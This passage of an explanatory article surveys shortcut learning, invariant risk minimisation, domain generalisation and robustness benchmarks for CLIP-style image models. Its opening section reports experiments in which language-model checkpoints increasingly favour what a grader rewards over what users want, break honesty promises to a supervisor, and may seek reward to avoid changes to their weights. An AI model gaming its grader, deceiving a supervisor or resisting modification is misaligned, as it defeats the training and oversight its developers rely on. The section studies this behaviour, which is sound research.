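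To change those beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. Stating a new preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may not believe it or may recognise a test. GPT-5.5, in one of their examples, did recognise the test and wrote the code that users wanted. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the same model on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party likes, not how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated that behaviour.

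In preliminary experiments the documents had described only one party's preference, and this failed in an instructive way. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law and began to use them. A model that adopts the grader's style may similarly have concluded that users want it too. Setting the two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

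R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers use log-odds instead of shares so that a change can still show up when a style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. They then applied it to checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from a run that developed the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 without any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its choices between two other parties,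 such as users and European law, changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become generally more suggestible. The strength of the trend varied from test to test.

In a further experiment, the model promised a supervisor to be honest and then faced a task it could complete only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
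|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% is close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the documents in that condition did not make it much more dishonest. The large change came in the other condition, where it learned that honesty was rewarded and largely stopped breaking its promises. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty and so made it more salient.

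Training that specifically rewarded cheating on tests had an even clearer effect, raising gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results establish that beliefs about the grader influence what the models do, but they give less evidence about why. A model may value the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own weights, and the measure does not distinguish between these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make several related motives plausible. It is also unclear how far the o3 run belongs with the coin and cheese experiments. If its graders sometimes gave full marks for cheating, a model that followed them would have earned more than an honest one, and the cause would be a faulty reward. The experiment does not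 show whether this happened or whether the model learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

The measurements apply to coding tasks, and the documents may have favoured one party in a way the researchers overlooked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning need not always produce reward-seeking.

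Moving the coin would not work against reward-seeking. An agent that runs right loses reward in a level where the coin has moved, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards loses nothing on a new coding task, because the grader scores that task too. If the model guesses wrongly, the lost reward may only teach it to guess better. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a broader range of training tasks would remove reward-seeking.

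### A prediction about varied training

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It uses a mathematical toy model to explore when reinforcement learning should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. Arguments about how training changes a model's traits have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make them testable. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

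A simplified calculation shows how variety could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment in two ways. It can use a habit that works only there, which it tries at first in a small share h of its attempts, or it can reason about what the grader wants, which works everywhere and which it tries in a smaller share g. Everything else fails. Training reinforces a strategy only when the model uses it, and under a standard learning rule (policy gradient) a small share p grows at the rate

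dp/dt = ηp²,

where η is the learning rate and t counts the training steps in which the strategy could be used. The solution is p = p₀/(1 − ηp₀t), with p₀ the starting share. It stays small for a long time and then rises steeply as t approaches 1/(ηp₀).

If N environments divide the training equally, each local habit gets only one step in N. It takes off after about N/(ηh) steps in total. Reasoning about the grader gets practice in every environment and takes off after about 1/(ηg). It comes first if

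N > h/g.

With h at 1% and g at 0.01%, this requires more than 100 environments. With fewer, the habits take off first. Whichever strategy takes off first earns most of the available reward, which leaves little to reinforce the other. Training must also be long enough for that strategy to take off.

In this calculation, a strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar trade-off, with a roughly straight boundary between the two outcomes when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The calculation assumes that the habits have nothing in common. In practice, a skill such as careful debugging also carries over from one coding task to the next, so it would benefit from variety in the same way, even though it doesn't involve reasoning about the grader.

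The o3 measurements do not test this prediction, because they compare earlier and later checkpoints of one run, which differ in the amount of training. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure how strongly each copy favours what its grader rewards.

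## What more data can and cannot fix in principle

More data can mean three things. A developer can draw more examples from the same source, which leaves the spurious correlation as strong as before. They can add counterexamples, such as cows on sand, which weaken it. Or they can collect data from other sources, where the correlation may be stronger or weaker, and record which source each example came from. In CoinRun, more levels of the original kind would not have helped, but moving the coin in 2% of levels did. The distinction is less clear in other tasks, because the original source often contains some exceptions.

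### The least-norm example with more examples

In the earlier example with 100 points, a linear model could use a small core feature, use a larger spurious one, or memorise. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of examples. A negative margin means the model misclassifies a new minority example.

| Training examples | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin of a new minority example |
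|---|---|---|---|
| 90 majority, 10 minority | 2.68 | 0.58 | −0.31 |
| 900 majority, 100 minority | 7.83 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 900 majority, 10 minority | 2.88 | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| 90 majority, 30 minority | 4.74 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 100 majority, no minority | 0.10 | 0.98 | −0.97 |
| 1,000 majority, no minority | 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

Ten times as many examples in the same proportions are enough to fix the problem. A model that ignores the core feature has to memorise 100 exceptions instead of 10, which raises its sum of squared weights from 37 to 361. For a model that relies on the core feature alone, that sum is 100 however many examples there are. With a 90/10 split, the model starts to classify new minority examples correctly at about 220 training examples, of which 22 are exceptions.

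A developer who can choose which examples to add needs far fewer of them. With the 90 majority examples held fixed, 20 minority examples are just enough. Adding 810 majority examples and no minority examples makes the model slightly worse, so the larger sample helped because of the minority examples it contained.

If the source never produces an exception, sample size makes almost no difference. The spurious weight is ten times the core weight at every sample size, and the spurious feature is also ten times as large, so it contributes 100 times as much to the score as the core feature. The model misclassifies every new example in which the spurious feature is reversed.

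The example is optimistic about large samples in one respect, because its core feature can separate the classes with a fixed norm. In the digit images of Nagarajan and colleagues, the norm needed to fit the images without using colour grew with the number of images. If that norm grew like the square root of the sample size and the minority made up 1% of the data, the ratio r in their bounds would be 0.1 at every sample size. The spurious weight could then never fall below 1 − 2√0.1, or about 0.37.

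### A theory of when models switch features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. Imagine sending the labels of N photographs to somebody who already has the photographs. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever the rule leaves uncertain. If the rule gives the correct label a probability q, that label takes log₂(1/q) bits. Leaving out the bits that even perfect knowledge of the probabilities could not save, the total cost is

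bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per label.

The theory assumes that training returns the model with the lowest total. Take a simple rule that needs K₁ bits to describe and e₁ excess bits per label, and a more complex but more accurate one with K₂ and e₂. The totals are equal when K₁ + Ne₁ = K₂ + Ne₂, which gives

N = (K₂ − K₁)/(e₁ − e₂).

If the shape rule for cows takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the ground rule and saves 0.1 bit per label, the switch to the shape rule comes at 20,000 photographs. With fewer, its better predictions save less than the 2,000 extra bits needed to describe it. The saving is 0.1 bit per label if the ground rule is right 98.7% of the time and the shape rule is always right.

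The stronger the correlation, the more examples it takes to reach the switch. With the same 2,000 bits, the switch comes at about 2,500 examples if the ground predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and at about 175,000 if it does so 99.9% of the time. The number of exceptions in those samples varies much less, from about 620 to about 175, so here too the switch depends mostly on the exceptions. If the ground always predicts the label correctly, the saving per label is zero and no sample is large enough to cause the switch.

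Above this lower threshold, the core feature is favoured over a simple shortcut. There can also be an upper threshold, above which a more complex shortcut is favoured. Suppose some photographs are too blurred for the shape to settle the label, and a third rule recognises the farm where each photograph was taken. If the farm rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shape rule but saves another 0.05 bits per label, it needs the fewest bits in total above 200,000 examples. The shape rule then needs the fewest only between 20,000 and 200,000. If the farm rule took just 500 more bits to describe, the shape rule would never need the fewest, and training would switch directly from the ground rule to the farm rule at about 16,700 examples.

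The upper threshold exists only under structural conflict, where more data from the same source eventually makes the model less reliable elsewhere.

### Testing the theory on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested both thresholds on a version of the coloured-digit task in which the network decides whether a digit is below 5. Their images came from two sources with opposite colour codes, so red meant "5 or more" in one and "below 5" in the other.

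To study the lower threshold, they took three quarters of the images from one source. Colour alone then predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while the digit always did. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit.

To study the upper threshold, they drew equally from both sources, so colour alone could not predict the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels and added a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of each image, with 50 possible patterns for each source. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can identify an image's source and then predict its label exactly from the colour. As the theory predicts, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sample sizes and then fell as the networks learned the patterns.

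The researchers estimated the bits for each rule by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the excess error on new examples until the network had learned the rule. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples. Across settings with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed sample sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976.

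The agreement is strong, but the problem was small, with networks of two hidden layers and images of 32 × 32 pixels. The theory also compares models that each use a separate set of features, whereas the trained networks moved gradually from one feature to another. Because the estimates come from training the same kind of network on each feature, a developer can't get them for a cue that nobody has identified and isolated. This makes it hard to act on the paper's suggestion that limiting the training data could keep a model below the upper threshold.

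Marty and colleagues trained their networks until they stopped improving. With a fixed training budget, the switch to the core feature could happen at a larger dataset size than the theory predicts, because the XOR theorem shows that a shortcut can delay learning of the core feature even when there is enough data to learn it. Pretraining may reduce the lower threshold, because a network that has already learned useful features from other data needs fewer additional bits to encode the core rule.

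### Adding counterexamples

Counterexamples can also remove a conflict between fitting the training data and generalising. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label in 98% of the training data. Ordinary training produced a model that was nearly 99% accurate on that data but only about 14% accurate on test data with the colours reversed, while a rule that used only shape was about 85% accurate on both. Enough counterexamples to bring the agreement below 85% would make shape the better single predictor, although colour would still carry some information about the label unless the agreement was exactly 50%.

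Developers usually don't know every cue that needs counterexamples, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examined whether training on some spurious correlations helps with others. It fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, one with 11 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. It replaced a growing share of the ordinary training examples with examples of spurious correlations, then tested the models on kinds of correlation absent from training. Accuracy on these new kinds rose as the training set covered more kinds, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell. The models may have learned another shortcut, discounting familiar cues even where those cues pointed to the right answer.

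Experimenters can also set the cue themselves, independently of everything that normally goes with it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proves a result that shows why this can be necessary. Suppose a hidden factor C influences both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. X and Y are then correlated, as they could be if X caused Y. A learner whose reward depends only on X and Y gets no signal that rules out the causal link, however many cases it observes. If it can set X directly, it will find that Y does not respond. The proof concerns a small causal diagram and assumes that the learner can control X, which is not possible when developers train on archived hospital records, for example.

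### Learning from several sources

Sometimes the cue varies without any intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two collections of cow photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. Comparing the collections shows that grass is a spurious cue, which neither collection shows alone, provided the developer keeps them separate. Splitting one dataset in half at random would not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Shuffling can also destroy useful information. For example, the standard dataset of handwritten digits came from different groups of writers, but its creators mixed the groups so that the training and test sets would be alike.

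Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method that learns features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source. In the original coloured-digit task, a classifier that sees only the digit should assign its prediction a probability of 75% in both training sources. One that sees only the colour should assign 80% in one source and 90% in the other, so no single colour-based classifier is optimal in both.

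Searching directly for such features is hard, so in practice IRM uses a penalty. Let f be the model's output and R_e its average error in source e. Training minimises

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

The derivative measures whether scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the error in that source. A model that relies on colour is overconfident in the 80% source or underconfident in the 90% source, and either one adds to the penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the average error.

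Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the error in the worst source amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the sources. In their example, the label Y is the sum of a cause X₁ and noise, and a second input X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. In one source, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, and the best linear prediction gives X₂ a weight of 0.91. In the other, both variances are 20 and the weight is 0.95. Training on any mixture of the two sources therefore gives X₂ a large weight, although X₂ is an effect of the label and its link with Y can change. When X₁ is the only input, its best weight is exactly 1 in both sources.

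### A penalty weaker than the principle

IRM's practical penalty can accept models that the principle would reject. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the coloured-digit task to two inputs, the digit's class and its colour. In their counterexample, the digit indicates the correct class 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one source and 75% in the other. All the models in the table predict the class that the digit indicates, but their outputs differ in strength, where 1 is certainty and 0 is no preference.

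| Model | Output when digit and colour agree | Output when they conflict | Error when colour is right 80% of the time | Error when colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Digit only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

A model trained with IRM relies on colour more than one trained the ordinary way. It is overconfident when digit and colour agree and underconfident when they conflict. In both sources these errors cancel, so rescaling all the outputs together would not help, and the penalty is zero.

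More sources of a similar kind do not help. Kamath and colleagues show that IRM chooses the same model however many sources are added in which colour is right more than 72% of the time. It chooses the digit-only model only if colour is right between 29% and 71% of the time on average. The fault here lies in the penalty, because the two original sources already contain enough information. Only the digit-only model and one that always outputs zero satisfy the full principle on those sources.

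When the researchers trained ordinary networks on images with these proportions, IRM did about as badly as standard training, rather than worse. On the original coloured digits it did much better than standard training. But Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings partly by accuracy on the reversed test data, which a developer would not have. Choosing by the training objective alone would have picked a model with a higher test error than one that always outputs zero. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later reported that, on coloured digits with the colours reversed, IRM reached 21.5% accuracy and standard training 21.1%, far below IRM's original 66.9%. The two experiments may differ in more than the choice of settings, but IRM's early success clearly depended on details that the principle does not specify.

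The number of examples within each source also matters, because random variation makes even a stable link look slightly different from one sample to the next. To imitate this effect, Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in three sources by at most half a percentage point. The only model that still met a strict stability requirement was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty tolerates small differences, but nobody has a principled way to choose the penalty's size.

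### More cues than sources

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many sources IRM needs when it has unlimited examples from each. In the linear case, IRM recovers the core features if there are more sources than independent source-specific features. Otherwise, its best solution uses some of the source-specific features.

An example with two cues shows why. In source A, the first cue shifts from its average by 3 in the direction of the label, and the second by 1. In source B, the first shifts by 1 and the second by 3. The sum of the cues therefore shifts by 4 in both sources. If the noise is also the same, the sum looks perfectly stable, and using it lowers the error. But in a new hospital or country where the shifts are 1 and −2, the sum shifts by 1 away from the label. Adding that third source to the training data would expose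 the problem, because no combination of the two cues has the same non-zero shift in all three.

Each extra source rules out one such combination. An X-ray may carry dozens of traces of the scanner, the department and the patient's position, but most developers have data from only a few hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires more sources as the dimension of the data grows, although they found that two were often enough in experiments.

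Non-linear models have more freedom, and Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only the core features near the training data but behaves like an ordinary model everywhere else. When there are many source-specific features, this model differs from the ideal one on so few training examples that the penalty is negligible, and telling the two apart would take exponentially many examples. If the correlations reverse in a sufficiently distant new source, the model's accuracy there can be close to zero. The proof shows that IRM's objective permits this model, but not that training would find it. Ruling it out requires training sources that roughly cover the conditions in which the model will be used, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well in that case.

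Extra sources can identify the core feature if its link with the label stays fixed across sources, the link of every spurious cue varies, and no combination of those cues has a stable link with the label. The method must also be able to detect the variation. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that with a single source, the invariance principle reduces to ordinary training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature also looks invariant when all the sources share it, as when every hospital treats a collapsed lung with a chest tube. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls invariant risk minimisation (IRM) "doubly underspecified" because developers see only some of the possible sources and only finitely many examples from each.

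Kamath and colleagues give a more hopeful result for sources that differ in a regular way. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities change analytically with some underlying quantity (a strict form of smoothness), almost any two sources are enough to identify the features that are stable across the whole family. If the change is merely continuous, even infinitely many sources from one part of the range can mislead. A developer can rarely check which case applies. Experimenters can avoid the question by constructing the sources themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does this for text by varying the strength of each shortcut.

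### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for learning from several sources under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, had seven datasets, nine methods and three ways of choosing settings. Carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled sources matched the state of the art on all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because data from where the model will be used are normally unavailable.

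One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train models on three styles and test them on the fourth. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects results in which ordinary training averages 85.5% accuracy, IRM 83.5%, and CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across sources, 86.2%.

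These comparisons show that the special methods got little more out of the extra sources than ordinary training did. They don't show that extra sources are useless, because ordinary training received them too. PACS is also a weak test of IRM's central idea, because it was not designed around a cue whose strength varies between styles. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the results do not vindicate ordinary training, which still fails. In their view, the results may only mean that a substantially better method has yet to appear.

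Newer studies have not overturned the main finding. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) builds on it with a similar comparison on data that combine several types of input. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave models information about the source of each image and improved on pooled training in most tests on PACS. The gain was marginal for the largest pretrained models, whose average accuracy reached 98.6% in one configuration, leaving little room for improvement.

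Good pretraining is not always enough. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning of a model pretrained on medical images with its own method, which kept the pretrained features fixed. Under distribution shift, the ordinarily fine-tuned model did significantly worse on every dataset.

Gains are larger when developers have some data from where they will use the model. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) combines several labelled sources with a few unlabelled examples from the target. Most existing methods did poorly in this setting, and some did worse than ordinary training. Many of them make the overall distribution of features similar across sources, which in bird photos can align the backgrounds instead of the birds. The paper's own method allows for a range of plausible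 target distributions. It improved on ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but by only 6.6 on coloured digits.

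## Comparisons of image models across model size and data size

Most developers start from a large model that somebody else pretrained on web images, rather than collecting counterexamples or comparing labelled sources. They hope that the model's size or the breadth of its data has removed the shortcuts. Hundreds of such models are public, so researchers can compare them. But larger models also tend to have more training data and newer designs, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effects of size, data and design.

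### Image-text models and zero-shot classification

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with captions. One of its networks turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another does the same for text. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs and moves each image's vector towards its own caption's and away from the others. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, write the loss for image i as

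−log [exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ)],

where xᵢ is the image's vector, yⱼ is the vector of caption j and τ is a scaling constant. A second term does the same for each caption.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a cow" for each class, and the model picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task.

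A model trained on captions can rely on spurious features just as one trained on labels can. If the only cow in a batch of photographs stands in the only green field, the model can use either the cow or the field to match the photograph to the only caption about a cow. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear version of CLIP relies on the background when the background is prominent enough and strongly correlated with the caption. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on images in which each kind of object usually had its own background colour. Training with the contrastive loss made the models no more robust to this correlation than ordinary training with labels did, even when the captions named the background colour.

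### The accuracy line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One test set was ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet's original test set. Every standard model did worse on the new photographs, but these models' accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The relationship is linear when the two accuracies are plotted on suitably rescaled axes.

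If β(a) is the accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy a, the model's effective robustness is

accuracy on the new data − β(accuracy on the ordinary data).

A better model usually falls further along the line, with an effective robustness of zero. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not move models above the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this did not work reliably. One network trained on 300 million Google images scored 1.1 points above the line, while another trained on the same images scored 0.2 points below it.

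*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for satellite images and several other kinds of data. It also tested models trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images, and found that adding images from the same source moved a model along the same line. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) found the same pattern in CLIP. It compared 84 CLIP models on photographs labelled by what makes them unusual, such as the background or the pose. For each factor, models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from the LAION collection followed one trend, while models trained on OpenAI's data followed another. On unusual backgrounds, CLIP models had no special advantage over other models of the same overall accuracy.

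The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data does not hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on microscope images of tissue from a new hospital. The differences remained after they averaged ten runs of each model, so the random seed was not the only cause.

Some of CLIP's robustness comes from having seen images like the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed such images from the training data, and accuracy on sketches fell by a relative 11%, so close matches don't explain most of the performance. The variety of the training images explains some of the rest. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP models trained on more styles of image did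 better on an unseen style, though still worse than models that had seen similar examples. Training on clip art and paintings helped with sketches, while training on infographics hardly did.

Accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 could also follow a straight line if every model used the same shortcut. ImageNetV2 was gathered like ImageNet, so most of its photographs probably show objects against their usual backgrounds. Suppose 95% of a test set has the usual background, and a new model raises accuracy on those images from 90% to 94% but lowers it on the rest from 60% to 40%. Average accuracy rises from 88.5% to 91.3%, even though the model is worse on images with unusual backgrounds. Detecting this requires measuring accuracy separately for the two groups of images.

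### 194 models on three tests

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured worst-group accuracy for 194 public image-text models. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. All the tests were zero-shot. They used ImageNet to measure ordinary accuracy and CelebA to test whether gender misleads a model about hair colour.

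The third test, UrbanCars, has two misleading cues. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background, along with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type (compact, sports car or sedan) or a rural type (truck, jeep or pickup). Car type, background and object can each be urban or rural, which gives eight groups.

Sarridis and colleagues first calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

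| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6%, respectively.

These correlations don't control for other differences between models, so the researchers isolated single factors by comparing models that matched in their other main features. The next table shows the average change in points. These image networks cut a picture into square patches before processing it, so smaller patches preserve more detail.

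| What changes | Comparisons | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 26 | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Patches of 32 pixels instead of 16 | 7 | −3.8 | +1.6 | −6.8 |
| Higher image resolution | 25 | +1.7 | −0.3 | +3.4 |

The average loss of 4.2 points doesn't establish that larger models generally do worse on UrbanCars. They did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons, worse in 13 and equally well in one. The comparisons also overlap, because they include every pair of sizes within 11 groups of models. In the nine comparisons of SigLIP models, which were trained on Google's WebLI data, the larger model did 14.9 points worse on average. In the other 17, it did 1.5 points better on average. The matched comparisons therefore show only that increasing model size doesn't reliably help.

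Individual results are also erratic. In one SigLIP 2 series, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the models grew. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 34.4% means the model leaned towards one answer in at least one group. The cues could cause this, but so could class descriptions whose wording favours one type of car throughout.

Sarridis and colleagues checked whether wording affected the results by repeating the tests with 80 sentence templates. The correlation between parameters and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Data size still had the stronger correlation, but model size now showed a weak relation instead of none. The test set-up also seems to matter a great deal. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report 87.2% on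 UrbanCars for a large version of OpenAI's CLIP, whereas models trained on OpenAI's data average 48.7% in the 2026 study.

Larger models had their clearest advantage when the context helped. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the added object did, and 0.16 when both did. For data size, the correlation stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four groups.

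Sarridis and colleagues attribute the decline from CelebA to UrbanCars to the number of cues. Comparing two datasets cannot establish this, because portraits and images of cars pasted onto backgrounds differ in many other ways, and in UrbanCars the added object alone weakened the correlation much more than the background alone. The study also leaves out proprietary models and models above 3.6 billion parameters.

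### Quantity and curation of web data

More web data is hard to classify as "more of the same" or "data that break the pattern", because a larger crawl brings both. Developers can also curate the data, usually by training a filter to keep the image-caption pairs that match well. Sarridis and colleagues report average results for each training dataset, including these:

| Training data | Treatment | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
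|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Curated | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Curated | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | Curated from CommonPool | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-13M | Unfiltered | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool-128M | Unfiltered | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
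| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | Unfiltered | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

The researchers attribute the difference between 78.7% and 54.1% to curation alone, but this comparison is not controlled. Each figure is an average over models of different designs. DFNDR-2B also adds a step called dataset reinforcement to filtering, and it comes from the same project as MobileCLIP2, the model family with the best UrbanCars average. On UrbanCars, there is almost no difference between DFN-2B and LAION-2B, or between DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which are also pairs of similar size. On CelebA, however, curation raised the score from 52.7% for CommonPool-1B to 81.1% for DataComp-1B. The researchers also found that curated and larger datasets tended to do better in seven groups of models matched by family, resolution and patch size, which is stronger evidence than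 the averages.

The four CommonPool rows show how data size can correlate with robustness without removing a shortcut. A model with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet barely recognises objects at all, so its poor result on UrbanCars says little about cues. From 1 billion to 12.8 billion samples, the UrbanCars average did not improve, although ImageNet accuracy rose by about 21 points. (The models in these rows differ in design too.)

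The base-sized CLIP models in the patch-size test allow a closer comparison. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 66.4% to 67.2% with small patches, and from 52.0% to 66.0% with large ones. On CelebA, the same increase raised accuracy by 3.7 points with one patch size and lowered it by 1.6 points with the other.

### CounterAnimal

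UrbanCars is artificial, so Wang and colleagues built a natural equivalent, CounterAnimal. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and classified the photographs with a CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION images. When the model's accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the easiest and hardest backgrounds. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

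The model used for the selection has a gap of 30.2 points, which is partly built in. Other CLIP models provide a fairer test:

| Model size | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Base | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Base | DFN, 2 billion, curated | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| Large | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
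| Large | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large | DFN, 2 billion, curated | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| Largest (bigG) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Larger models and models trained on curated data had clearly smaller gaps, while training on five times as much LAION data reduced the gap by less than two points. Part of the improvement comes from higher overall accuracy. The base model trained on 2 billion LAION images makes 1.75 times as many errors on hard backgrounds as on easy ones, and the largest model makes 1.85 times as many, so the relative disadvantage has not shrunk. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they measure effective robustness instead of the gap.

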